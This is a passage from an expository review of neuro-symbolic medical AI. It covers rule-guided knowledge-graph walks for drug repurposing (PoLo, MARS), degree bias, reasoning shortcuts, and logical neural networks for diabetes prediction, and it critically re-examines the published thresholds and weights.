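A model can also answer a question by following a path through the graph, so that each prediction comes with the path that led to it. For Alice, the path might run from her to fever and then to flu. During training, rules favor some kinds of path over others. Unlike embeddings trained with rules, this approach gives doctors a trace they can check. Researchers have tested it mainly on predicting what drugs treat and how they work, not on diagnosis.

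### Walking from a drug to a disease

Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) introduced PoLo, short for "policy-guided walks with logical rules", in *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*. They tested it on Hetionet, which combines 29 public databases and contains 1,552 compounds and 137 diseases. Of Hetionet's 2.25 million triples, 755 record that a compound treats a disease. PoLo's task is to find treatments missing from the graph.

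Hetionet is hard to search because its entities have 96 links on average, compared with about 20 and 2 in two standard benchmarks. Three steps from a typical entity therefore allow close to a million different walks. PoLo trains a program, called an agent, to choose among them. The agent starts at a drug, and at each step it can follow any link from its current entity or stay put. A neural network scores each option using the embeddings of the relation and the entity it leads to, along with a summary of the path so far. The network converts these scores into probabilities, and the agent picks an option at random according to them. The entity it reaches after three steps is its answer.

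Hetionet has two short paths from the cancer drug sorafenib to kidney cancer:

- sorafenib binds the gene AURKC, pazopanib also binds AURKC, and pazopanib treats kidney cancer
- sorafenib treats liver cancer, and liver cancer resembles kidney cancer

On the first path, the agent has to follow "binds" backwards to get from AURKC to pazopanib, so the program gives every link an inverse that runs the other way.

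A metapath is a path with each name replaced by its type. The first path becomes "compound binds gene, another compound binds that gene, that compound treats disease". Each metapath gives the conditions of a rule that concludes "the first compound treats the disease". Liu and colleagues took ten of the 1,206 metapaths evaluated by Project Rephetio, which created Hetionet. To estimate each rule's confidence, they sampled 5,000 matching paths and counted how often the first compound treated the disease at the end.

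| Confidence | The rule suggests a drug for a disease if the drug ... |
|---|---|
| 0.446 | belongs to the same class as a drug that treats the disease |
| 0.265 | resembles a drug that resembles a drug that treats the disease |
| 0.184 | binds a gene associated with the disease |
| 0.182 | resembles a drug that treats the disease |
| 0.169 | relieves symptoms of another disease, as does a drug that treats this one |
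| 0.143 | binds the same gene as a drug that treats the disease |
| 0.058 | shares a side effect with a drug that treats the disease |
| 0.040 | treats a disease that resembles this one |
| 0.017 | resembles a drug that binds a gene associated with the disease |
| 0.004 | binds a gene active in a part of the body that the disease affects |

Seven of the ten rules rely on analogy with a treatment already in the graph. The other three use no known treatment and reach the disease through a gene. One of these also goes through a similar drug, and another through a part of the body.

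When a training walk ends, the agent receives a reward:

R = c + b · λ · s

Here c is 1 if the walk ended at a disease that the drug is known to treat, and 0 otherwise. The value s is the confidence of the rule that the path matches, or 0 if it matches none of the ten. The designer chooses λ, which scales the bonus, and sets b either to 1, so that every rule-following walk receives the bonus, or to c, so that only correct ones do. With λ = 2, the walk through AURKC and pazopanib receives a reward of 1 + 2 × 0.143 ≈ 1.29. A correct walk through another drug in sorafenib's class receives 1.89, and a correct walk that follows no rule receives 1. Training then makes the choices on highly rewarded walks more probable. With λ = 0, PoLo has no bonus and becomes an earlier system, MINERVA, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the bonus.

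To make a prediction, the program searches for the most probable paths from a drug and ranks diseases by the probabilities of the paths that reach them. A path's probability is the probability that the agent takes it, not that the drug works. The program does not use the rule confidences at this stage.

### What the rule bonus added

Liu and colleagues trained on 483 of the known treatments, tuned the settings on 121 and tested on the remaining 151. Random guessing among 137 diseases would put the right one in the top ten about 7 per cent of the time.

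| Model | Basis of the prediction | Ranked first (%) | In top ten (%) | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | vectors | 9.9 | 44.4 | 0.205 |
| ComplEx | vectors | 15.2 | 47.0 | 0.250 |
| AnyBURL | rules mined from the graph | 22.9 | 55.3 | 0.322 |
| pLogicNet | vectors and weighted rules | 22.5 | 52.3 | 0.333 |
| MINERVA | walks without a rule bonus | 26.4 | 59.3 | 0.370 |
| PoLo | walks with a rule bonus | 31.4 | 60.9 | 0.402 |
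| PoLo, pruned | only the walks that follow a rule | 33.7 | 64.1 | 0.430 |

Both path-walking methods clearly outperformed the embeddings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to embeddings being trained to reproduce direct links, whereas most paths that explain a treatment have two or more steps. The advantage did not hold on the general-knowledge benchmark FB15k-237, where PoLo's MRR was 0.302, compared with 0.418 for TransE and 0.432 for AnyBURL.

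The bonus added 0.032 to the MRR. With 151 test links, PoLo's lead over MINERVA amounts to seven or eight more diseases ranked first and two or three more in the top ten. Both models' scores are averages over five training runs, but every run used the same test links, so the averages are weak evidence of how the two would compare on other drugs. Discarding the walks that followed no rule added another 0.028 to the MRR.

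The ten rules are also useful without a neural network. *Integrating Logical Rules Into Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning for Drug Repurposing* (2020), a workshop paper on an earlier version of PoLo, reports that AnyBURL had an MRR of 0.210 with its own learned rules and 0.354 with the metapaths from Project Rephetio. In the same comparison, MINERVA scored 0.357 and the early PoLo scored 0.396.

The bonus changed the agent's behaviour only slightly. PoLo's test walks followed one of the ten rules 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for MINERVA, which received no reward for following them. Rule-following walks ended at a correct disease 19.0 per cent of the time for PoLo and 17.6 per cent for MINERVA.

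The side-effect rule accounted for 37.3 per cent of PoLo's walks, or roughly nine in ten of those that followed any rule. This is odd because the rule's confidence is 0.058, which gives it one of the smallest bonuses. Even with λ = 5, the highest value that Liu and colleagues tried, the rule adds 0.29 to the reward, while the drug-class rule adds 2.23. If the bonus had been steering the agent, the agent should have followed the drug-class rule more often than the side-effect rule.

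These paths can also be poor explanations. PoLo suggested ergocalciferol, a form of vitamin D, for high blood pressure. In one supporting path, ergocalciferol can cause irreversible kidney failure, captopril can also cause it, and captopril treats high blood pressure. Each step is a triple in Hetionet and the whole path matches a listed rule, but a shared harm to the kidneys is hardly a reason to expect vitamin D to lower blood pressure. Liu and colleagues point out that a public registry lists ten clinical studies of ergocalciferol for hypertension. The listing shows that researchers thought the idea was worth testing, but the treatment may not have worked.

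### Mining rules from the graph

AnyBURL, the rule miner in the table, learns its rules without expert input. It samples random paths for a fixed time, turns them into general rules by replacing entities with variables, and estimates each rule's confidence. It discards low-confidence rules and applies the rest.

Several rules often support the same disease, so AnyBURL must combine their confidences into one score. If the drug-class rule (0.446) and the shared-gene rule (0.143) both suggest kidney cancer for sorafenib, AnyBURL can take the higher confidence, 0.446, or use the noisy-or formula, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.446)(1 − 0.143) ≈ 0.53. Noisy-or treats the rules as independent evidence, which is wrong if both rely on the same drug, such as pazopanib. A refinement called SAFRAN is designed to avoid this double counting.

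*Explainable drug repurposing via path-based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2023) presents XG4Repo, which starts from AnyBURL's rules. A neural network generates further rules, and another component learns how much weight each rule should have when predicting treatments. On 82 test links from Hetionet, XG4Repo had an MRR of 0.612, compared with 0.520 for AnyBURL and 0.359 for MINERVA. The confidence intervals of the rule-based systems overlap, so their order is uncertain, but XG4Repo's lead over MINERVA is clearer. The paper's table also lists PoLo's published score of 0.402, which is not comparable because PoLo had fewer training links and a different test set. AnyBURL scored 0.520 here but 0.322 in another paper, which gives an idea of how much the set-up matters.

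Readable rules did better than a neural agent's walks in this experiment, but the highest-scoring rules are not obviously medical reasons. For the correct prediction that epirubicin treats breast cancer, XG4Repo gave its highest score, 1,793, to the side-effect rule and 1,007 to the next one. Several of the compared models also proposed prednisone for osteoporosis, a condition that prednisone can cause. Jiménez and colleagues warn that paths can lead to contraindications and that experts must check every prediction.

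*Neuro-symbolic XAI for Computational Drug Repurposing* (Drancé, Boudin and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches by giving PoLo 630 rules that AnyBURL had mined from another drug graph, OREGANO. PoLo's MRR was 0.498, but its predictions used only 10 of the rules, the most common about 600,000 times and the second most common about 21,000 times. Drancé and colleagues note that AnyBURL ranks rules by how well they describe the data, not by medical relevance. They suggest filtering out medically implausible rules or asking clinicians to write the rules.

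### Checking whether the rules guided the agent

In *MARS*, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) distinguish mechanistic paths, which trace physical events in the body, from associative paths, which rely on similarity between drugs. Associative paths may help with a drug already on the market, but they are no use for a new compound, which has no recorded side effects or treatments. Associative paths also do not show how any drug works.

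Their system, also called MARS, therefore predicts which biological process a drug induces. Its graph, MoA-net, has 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins, 86 biological processes and 1,622 known links from drugs to processes. In one mechanistic path, cortisone acetate increases the activity of the glucocorticoid receptor, which interacts with the protein COX, which takes part in inflammation. MARS has six rules of this form. In each, a drug raises or lowers the activity of a protein, the effect passes through up to two protein interactions, and the last protein takes part in the process.

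MARS keeps PoLo's walk and reward but learns the rule weights. All six start at 0.5. In the simpler version, the program compares how often the agent used a rule in a batch of training walks with how often it would have done so if it had used all the rules equally. If this ratio is μ, the weight w changes to

w + 2αw · (μ − 1)/(μ + 1)

where α sets the speed of learning. With a weight of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a rule used three times as often as expected, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.55. The main version of MARS also gives credit for partial matches. It cuts successful paths and rules into two-step fragments and raises a rule's weight when its fragments are common. A weight therefore reflects how often the agent succeeds by a certain kind of route and is not the probability that the rule is correct. It also reinforces itself, since a rule that the agent uses more often earns a larger bonus,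 which encourages the agent to use it again.

At first, most of the agent's successful walks followed none of the six rules. They followed an associative pattern instead: if drugs A and B both induce one process, and B induces a second, then A induces the second too. PoLo's side-effect rule has the same form, so DeLong and colleagues reran PoLo on Hetionet without it, using only mechanistic rules. The MRR was 0.431, with a standard deviation of 0.035 over four runs, compared with the published 0.402. The side-effect pattern was still the agent's most common path.

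PoLo's agent did not need the side-effect rule to take side-effect paths. The rule only appeared to guide the agent, because it described a route the agent already favored. DeLong and colleagues replaced the rules but kept the bonus, so their experiment does not show that the bonus is useless. It does show that frequent matches between paths and a rule are not evidence that the rule had any influence.

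### Degree bias

DeLong and colleagues suspected that the predictions depended on how many links each entity has, known as its degree, rather than on the rules. They tested this with a program that swaps the ends of links at random. For example, it might replace "drug A induces process 1" and "drug B induces process 2" with "drug A induces process 2" and "drug B induces process 1". Every entity keeps its number of links, but most of the biological information is lost. The systems scored about as well on the shuffled graph as on the real one.

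This is possible because a process that many drugs induce is a good guess for almost any drug. A diagnostic model could similarly rank flu first for most patients because the graph has so many flu cases. This is partly justified, since common diseases are more likely. But the doctor would see a path from Alice through fever to flu, with no sign that the number of flu cases had decided the ranking.

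The learned weights offer a possible explanation for why the agent avoided the rules. Rules with two consecutive protein interactions consistently had lower weights than the others. Protein interactions make up about 90 per cent of the links in MoA-net, so an agent that starts along them can take many wrong paths. The associative route avoids these links and earns the basic reward more reliably, but without the bonus.

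DeLong and colleagues then removed the inverse links, so the agent could no longer step back from a process to another drug that induces it. The MRR of every system they tested fell below 0.1. Without the associative route, neither PoLo nor MARS could navigate through the proteins.

Trimming the graph solved much of this problem. The researchers deleted interactions between the most highly connected proteins until 10,000 of the 86,786 remained. Scores recovered even without the inverse links. With the inverse links restored, MARS mostly followed the rules, and shuffling the trimmed graph now sharply lowered its scores. The table shows the results on the trimmed graph with inverse links.

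| Model | MRR, all predictions | MRR, rule-following predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.269 | – |
| MINERVA | 0.450 | 0.137 |
| PoLo | 0.387 | 0.198 |
| MARS | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Degree-weighted path count | – | 0.508 |

MINERVA, which has no rules, had the best MRR over all predictions, but when only rule-following predictions counted, its score fell sharply, to below that of MARS. A user who wants a mechanism with each prediction should prefer MARS, but one who wants only a ranking would have little reason to choose it.

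The last row is a simple baseline with no neural network. It counts the paths between a drug and a process that match the rules, giving less weight to paths through highly connected entities. With the setting that DeLong and colleagues used, an entity with 100 links multiplies a path's contribution by about 0.16, and one with 4 links multiplies it by about 0.57. This baseline came within 0.027 of MARS, so the rules and the trimmed graph alone seem to be enough to get most of what MARS achieved through rule-following paths.

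The trimmed test was also small and somewhat favourable to rules. The program dropped every validation and test link that no longer had a directed path of at most four steps, which left 190 of about 650. DeLong and colleagues tested on 100 randomly chosen links from the full graph and found that a smaller test set alone did not raise the scores. But the links left after trimming were not a random selection, because each still had a directed path from drug to process, and in MoA-net such paths have the form of the six rules.

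The comparison with known mechanisms is the best evidence that the paths can be biologically correct. Of the 1,622 links from drugs to processes, 48 have a documented mechanism in DrugMechDB, a manually curated database, and 33 of these were in the trimmed test set. MARS found the correct sequence of proteins for all 33. For dexamethasone acetate, its path went from the glucocorticoid receptor to annexin A1, then phospholipase, and finally the production of leukotrienes, which are involved in inflammation. MINERVA did not connect the drug and the process in longer cases such as this. However, MARS makes 50 walks per test query, so a correct mechanism can appear among its paths without having determined the ranking.

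Trimming discards real interactions, as DeLong and colleagues acknowledge. They mention REx, a 2025 system whose reward accounts for how connected and how specific an entity is, as an alternative. They also concede that they cannot tell whether every associative path is a mistake. Two drugs with the same side effects may act on the same protein, in which case the analogy between them is reasonable evidence, though not a mechanism.

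### Right answers from misread inputs

DeLong and colleagues call this behaviour a reasoning shortcut. The term comes from research on a different kind of hybrid model, in which a neural network predicts concepts from an input, such as an image, and fixed rules then derive the answer from those concepts. The training data usually include the correct answers but not the concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a network that reads two handwritten digits and a rule that adds them. The training set has two examples: images of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. The network could learn to read every digit correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Both sums would still be right (3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5), although all four digits would be wrong. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic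 Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the problem as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Because the fit is already perfect, training for longer on the same data does not help.

Suppose a network examines a chest X-ray for an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm, and a rule diagnoses fluid around the lung if and only if both are present. To keep every diagnosis correct, the network must report both findings when both are present, but it can report each of the other three combinations (either finding alone, or neither) as any of those three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to diagnose every patient correctly. Only one of them always reports the right findings, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network always mistakes an enlarged heart for an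 obscured diaphragm and vice versa. Its diagnoses are still correct, but when a patient has only one finding, it reports the wrong one.

The X-ray network applies the rule to findings it has misread, whereas PoLo's agent reads the graph correctly but does not depend on the rule. Labelled findings can therefore correct the network, while the systems that walk the graph needed changes to the graph or the reward.

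### When shortcuts arise and what prevents them

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes, all of which the X-ray example can illustrate. The first is the rule, which gives the same diagnosis for several combinations of findings. The second is the network's architecture. If separate networks judged the heart and the diaphragm, each from its own part of the image, only the correct reading would fit the diagnoses, provided the training images covered all four combinations. The third is gaps in the training data. If every training patient had either both findings or neither, separate networks could still go wrong by always reporting an enlarged heart or always reporting an obscured diaphragm. The fourth is a training objective that rewards only the diagnosis.

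In their experiments, when the training set contained every possible pair of digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of the models that added almost perfectly had learned a shortcut, depending on the type of model. Processing the digits separately reduced this to zero. But when the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, separate processing was not enough to prevent shortcuts. One type of model had an F1 of 99.3 per cent on the sums and 0.2 per cent on the digits.

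A driving task gave a less extreme result on real images. The model had to use 21 concepts, including the presence of pedestrians and traffic lights, to choose actions such as "stop". Its F1 was 71.4 per cent for actions and 39.4 per cent for concepts. Training it on labelled concepts raised the concept F1 to 60.5 per cent but lowered the action F1 to 68.2 per cent. A hospital could face the same trade-off, along with the cost of having radiologists label each finding.

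The 2025 overview compares the main remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | trains the network on the correct findings | expensive, and may need labels for every combination |
| Add a second task | requires the same concepts to answer another question | needs a suitable task and labels for it |
| Add rules | removes ambiguity between concepts | needs expertise, and some rules cannot change |
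| Process parts separately | stops the network from mixing up different objects | needs inputs that divide into independent parts |
| Require reconstruction | makes the network rebuild the input from its concepts | hard for complex images, and does not catch swaps |
| Spread the predictions | discourages the network from overusing a few concepts | no guarantee that the concepts are right |

A second task can work very well. When the models had to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, their F1 for reading digits was above 98 per cent. For example, only 4 and 5 have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, so fewer misreadings fit the data. The other remedies were less dependable, and on the set with 16 digit pairs, no single one worked for all the models. Combining reconstruction, spreading and some labelled digits brought one model type to 96 per cent on the digits but left another at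 47 per cent.

Later work has tried to reduce the effort required. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) represents each concept with prototypes, which are averages computed from a few labelled examples, and the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. The method assumes that inputs with the same concept form a cluster. According to Marconato and colleagues, it prevented shortcuts on several artificial benchmarks but not on the driving task.

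*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a way to check, before training, whether the intended reading of the concepts is the only one that satisfies the rules. If other readings also satisfy them, accurate answers will not guarantee correct concepts. A separate tool, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts a task allows.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. In the first, a model satisfies a rule trivially, as when a model penalized for breaking rules learns never to predict viral pneumonia. In the second, the model uses its concepts, but with different meanings from the ones the designers intended, as with the misread digits.

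When a shortcut cannot be prevented, a model can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. Standard models tend to be confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. A method called bears averages five to ten versions of the network, which are encouraged during training to interpret the concepts differently while still giving correct answers. In the X-ray example, some versions might read a finding as an enlarged heart and others as an obscured diaphragm, so the average would be uncertain about both findings but confident about the diagnosis. A newer system, NeSyDM, matches or improves on bears with a single network. Neither removes the shortcut, but the uncertainty can help developers decide which findings are most worth paying a radiologist to label.

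## Building rules into the structure of a neural network

A designer can also build the rules into the network itself, so that each unit carries out one step of a rule, such as an "and" or an "or". The network's weights are then the rule's weights, so a doctor should be able to tell what the model computes by reading the rule. The main medical test of this idea involves predicting diabetes from a woman's measurements, which is much closer to diagnosis than finding new uses for drugs. The published details are also complete enough to check whether the printed rules describe what the network computes.

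### Rules that set only the layout

An early attempt based the network's layout on rules without changing its units. In *Medical Knowledge Embedding Based on Recursive Neural Network for Multi-Disease Diagnosis*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2018) annotated 2,988 patient records from a hospital in Harbin, China, by hand with help from medical professionals. They extracted 8,682 pieces of knowledge, mostly of the form "this symptom indicates this disease".

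For each patient, the program arranges the recorded symptoms and past diseases as the leaves of a Huffman tree, a branching diagram that puts common items near the root and rare ones further away. Each leaf has a vector. Wherever two branches meet, the program joins their vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a squashing function to produce a new vector. It repeats this down to the root, where it estimates the probability of each of 371 diseases.

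The best version, with 50 numbers per vector, ranked the actual disease in its top ten for more than 67 per cent of test patients and in its top five for more than 55 per cent. It outperformed a Markov logic network (the kind of weighted-rule model inside pLogicNet) that used the same medical knowledge. These figures cover 528 of the 626 test records because the other 98 had no usable evidence.

Jiang and colleagues call the vectors interpretable because, when plotted, diseases from the same category of the International Classification of Diseases form clusters. The clusters are evidence that the vectors are medically sensible, but they do not explain why angina ranks first for a particular patient. The rules determine which vectors are combined and in what order, but the combination itself is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and nothing makes it behave like a logical "and".

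### Units that compute "and" and "or"

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, built a network in which every unit has a logical meaning, with one unit for each basic statement and one for each "and", "or", "not" or "implies" in the rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) treats methods that replace ordinary units with logical ones as a separate family.

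The inputs are truth degrees. In the common form for two conditions, the "and" unit, or gate, computes

and(x, y) = max(0, min(1, β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)))

Here 1 − x is how far the first condition falls short of being fully true. The gate starts from β, subtracts each shortfall multiplied by its weight, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose "Alice has a fever" has a truth degree of 0.9 and "Alice was in contact with a flu patient" has 0.7. With β and both weights at 1, the gate returns 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6.

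"Not" is 1 − x, and "or" follows from the other two, since "x or y" means that x and y are not both false:

or(x, y) = 1 − and(1 − x, 1 − y)

Training adjusts β and the weights, so the network can learn that some conditions matter more than others. But training can also stop the gate from working as an "and". Suppose w₁ is 0.5, β and w₂ are 1, and a patient's first condition is completely false (x = 0) while the second is completely true (y = 1). The gate returns 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, or half true, although an "and" with one false condition should be false.

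### The constraints that protect the "and"

To prevent this, the designer picks a threshold of truth, α, between ½ and 1. A truth degree of at least α counts as true, and one of at most 1 − α counts as false. The gate then has to satisfy two requirements. When every condition is only just true, the result must still be true. When any one condition is only just false, the result must be false, even if the other condition is fully true. Putting these cases into the formula gives

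- β − (1 − α)(w₁ + w₂) ≥ α
- β − αw₁ ≤ 1 − α
- β − αw₂ ≤ 1 − α

Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021) explain in *Combining Rules and Embeddings via Neuro-Symbolic AI for Knowledge Base Completion* that checking these few cases is enough because the weights can't be negative. Raising an input therefore never lowers the output, so if the checked cases meet their requirements, all the others do too.

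The half-true gate fails the second constraint whatever the value of α. The plain gate with every parameter at 1 can also fail a constraint. With α = 0.7, two conditions at 0.7 count as true, but the gate returns 0.4, which does not count as true. For the same α, a gate with both weights at 4 and β at 3.1 satisfies the constraints, because it returns 0.7 when both conditions are at 0.7, and 0.3 when one is at 0.3 and the other at 1. Truth degrees between 0.3 and 0.7 count as neither true nor false, and the gate can fit the data more freely in that range. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) compares α to a knob that controls the size of this middle region.

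A little algebra shows what the constraints do to the weights. The first one sets a minimum for β and the second sets a maximum. Both can hold only if

(2α − 1)(w₁ − 1) ≥ (1 − α)w₂

The right-hand side is never negative, and 2α − 1 is positive whenever α is above ½, so w₁ must be at least 1. The same argument applies to w₂, to gates with more conditions and to "or" gates. (With α at exactly ½, the only gate allowed has both weights at 0 and always returns 0.5.) A weight between 0 and 1 in a logical neural network is therefore a sign that the constraints have been relaxed.

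There can be good reasons to relax the constraints on the weights. If no weight can fall to 0, the network can't learn to ignore a useless condition. Riegel and colleagues offer a version with extra "slack" numbers, which let a constraint lapse as its weight shrinks but add a penalty to the loss. They also offer a gate whose curve adjusts to its weights, so the constraints aren't needed. With this gate, a condition with a low weight can be false without making the whole "and" false, which they consider desirable. They admit that β is hard to interpret.

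Their full design would also suit medicine because each unit stores a lower and an upper bound on its truth degree, so a statement that nobody has checked has the bounds 0 and 1. The network reasons in both directions. If a rule is at least 0.9 true and its condition at least 0.8 true, then in the unweighted version the conclusion is at least 0.7 true. If a test shows that the conclusion is at most 0.2 true, the condition can be at most 0.3 true. When both the condition and the test result are recorded, the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which marks a contradiction. In one experiment, Riegel and colleagues inserted wrong axioms into a test ontology about universities, and the network located the contradictions and reduced the influence of the units responsible.

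### Predicting diabetes

In *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the weighted gates to diabetes, without the bounds or the two-way reasoning. They used records of 768 Pima women aged 21 or older. Each record has eight measurements: number of pregnancies, glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, diastolic blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), age, and a family-history score called the diabetes pedigree function. They trained on 80 per cent of the records and held out the remaining 154.

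The task is probably closer to predicting diabetes than diagnosing it. The highest glucose value in the data is 199 mg/dL, and doctors diagnose diabetes from this test at 200, so the records seem to cover women who did not yet meet the glucose criterion. The title of the 1988 paper that introduced the data also refers to forecasting the onset of diabetes.

Lu and colleagues wrote five rules by hand. Each condition has the form "this measurement is above its threshold", and the model learns the thresholds and gate weights during training. The table gives the rules and their results, alongside those of two of the five conventional models they compared. Percentages are rounded.

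| Model | Conditions | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose-BMI | glucose and BMI | 73.4 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 0.804 |
| Family-insulin | family history, insulin and age | 64.9 | 66.7 | 3.6 | 0.651 |
| Balanced | (family history and age) or (pregnancies, glucose and blood pressure) or (skin fold, insulin and BMI) | 79.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 0.826 |
| Multi-pathway | (family history and age) or (all six other measurements) | 80.5 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 0.846 |
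| Comprehensive | (glucose, insulin, BMI and pregnancies) or (family history and insulin) | 80.5 | 87.9 | 52.7 | 0.840 |
| Logistic regression | none | 76.2 | 72.8 | 51.2 | 0.826 |
| Random forest | none | 77.0 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 0.834 |

The choice of rule greatly affects performance. The family-insulin model found only 2 of the 55 diabetic women in the test group, and its accuracy was barely above the 64.3 per cent achieved by calling every woman healthy. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model's strict rule, which requires three conditions at once. The two best models join two pathways with an "or", and each classified 124 of the 154 women correctly.

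That is 3.5 points better than the random forest, but the two models may not have been tested on the same set of patients. The rule models' accuracies are all multiples of 1/154, as expected with 154 test patients. None of the five conventional models' accuracies are, and four of them are multiples of 1/768, which suggests that these models were tested by cross-validation, where every woman is in the test group once. If so, some of the gap could come from the rule models having an easier test group.

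The test group is also small. A result of 124 out of 154 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 74 to 87 per cent, which includes the random forest's 77 per cent. The reported result is also the best of five rules on the test patients, and Lu and colleagues do not describe a separate group for choosing among them. The safest conclusion is that suitable rules did about as well as the conventional models. That would still be useful if the rules accurately described the model.

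### Reading the learned thresholds

Lu and colleagues argue that the learned weights and thresholds give direct insight into each prediction, and that the thresholds for glucose and BMI agree with clinical knowledge. Their diagrams of the two best models show a threshold under each measurement. The next table matches the thresholds to the measurements in the order the rules list them.

| Measurement | Multi-pathway threshold | Comprehensive threshold | Median in the data |
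|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 37.8 | 57.8 | 117 |
| Insulin | 296.3 | 395.6 and 427.6 | 30.5 |
| BMI | 13.5 | 20.5 | 32 |
| Skin fold (mm) | 41.8 | not used | 23 |
| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | 51.6 | not used | 72 |
| Pregnancies | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Family history score | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Age | 49.3 | not used | 29 |

The comprehensive model has two insulin thresholds because insulin appears in both of its pathways. The thresholds near 300 and 400 must belong to insulin, since no other feature takes values in that range. In the pathways that contain glucose, no other threshold is above 58, so the glucose threshold could not be higher even if the thresholds were matched in the wrong order.

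A glucose level of 38 or 58 two hours after a sugary drink is dangerously low, not a sign of diabetes, and a BMI of 13.5 means severe underweight. Lu and colleagues notice that the glucose thresholds are below the median and suggest that even modest elevations can count towards a positive prediction, which makes up for the strictness of joining many conditions with "and". But almost every patient has a glucose level above 38, so requiring one rules out almost nobody.

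The insulin thresholds have the opposite problem. Both pathways of the comprehensive model require insulin above 395, so read literally, the model can flag only women above that level. Such values are rare in this group, where half the women have a recorded value of 30.5 or less. Yet the published precision and recall imply that the model flagged 33 of the 154 test patients, 29 of them correctly, so it must have flagged many women who did not satisfy the printed rule.

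The explanation is probably in how the model uses a threshold. For a measurement f and a threshold θ, the truth degree of "f is above θ" is

f · σ(f − θ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With raw measurements this would produce truth degrees above 100, so the measurements must have been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues do not describe the scaling. Dividing by the largest value is one simple possibility, and under it a glucose threshold of 37.8 becomes 0.19. Then:

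- glucose of 37.8, exactly at the threshold, has a truth degree of 0.10
- glucose of 117, the median, has 0.35
- glucose of 199, the highest in the data, has 0.69

On this scale, σ changes too slowly to act as a switch. The truth degree rises gradually with glucose over the whole range, with no abrupt change at 38, so the printed threshold is not a cut-off, although it looks like one. Similarly, a woman with low insulin would still partly satisfy the insulin condition.

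This matters for one of the main benefits that Lu and colleagues claim, that doctors can adjust the model. Suppose a doctor raises the glucose threshold from 38 to the diagnostic value of 200, so that the rule seems to require a diabetic glucose level. Under the scaling above, this lowers every woman's truth degree for the glucose condition but excludes no one. The median woman's truth degree falls only from 0.35 to 0.23, and a woman at 199 still has 0.50.

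Other rule networks also learn clinically meaningless thresholds. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) lists rules learned from a medical data set, one of which requires a feature to be above −269.8. If the feature can't be negative, as is usual for ages and blood tests, this condition is always true and makes the rule look more specific than it is.

### Reading the learned weights

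The diagrams also show a weight on every connection, ranging from 0.50 to 0.87 in the multi-pathway model and from 0.50 to 0.77 in the comprehensive model. Lu and colleagues give the same constraints as above, which force every weight to be at least 1. So either the training did not enforce the constraints or the printed weights are not the ones in the formula.

If training did not enforce the constraints, the gates are not really "and" gates. Without the cut-offs at 0 and 1, the formula is just a weighted sum:

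(β − w₁ − w₂) + w₁x + w₂y

Each condition adds points in proportion to its truth degree, and enough points from one condition can make up for the absence of another. With β at 1 and weights of about 0.5, the gate would return about 0.5 when one condition is entirely absent, as in the example with Alice. Many clinical scores add points, and a model can reasonably do the same. But a doctor who reads "family history and age" will think both are necessary, and in such a model they are not. Slack numbers would have much the same effect.

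If the weights were rescaled for display, their ratios could still show which conditions matter most within a gate. The usual rescaling, which Riegel and colleagues describe, divides by the largest weight, so at least one weight becomes exactly 1. Neither diagram shows a weight of 1, so any rescaling must have used a different method. The diagrams also omit β, which the reader would need to work out whether one missing condition is enough to block a diagnosis.

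The threshold formula is another reason to think the constraints were not in force. For a scaled measurement and a threshold of zero or more, the truth degree can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Each condition therefore falls at least 0.27 short of 1, and six conditions fall short by at least 1.6 in total. With either six or four conditions, a gate that satisfied the constraints would subtract more than its starting value and return 0 for every patient. The pathways containing glucose would then contribute nothing in both of the best models. That is hard to reconcile with their results, since the family-insulin model shows how little the measurements other than glucose achieve.

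The rules are therefore a poor guide to what the network computes, even though they are built into its structure. This doesn't make the predictions worse, since the accuracy figures measure what the network actually computed. The diabetes model is most likely a sum of smooth scores, in which case a doctor who reads it as a checklist will misjudge which patients it flags.

### Rounding the weights

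One remedy is to get rid of fractional weights before anyone reads the rules. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, do this with a different kind of network, despite the similar name. Their "and" multiplies where the earlier one subtracts:

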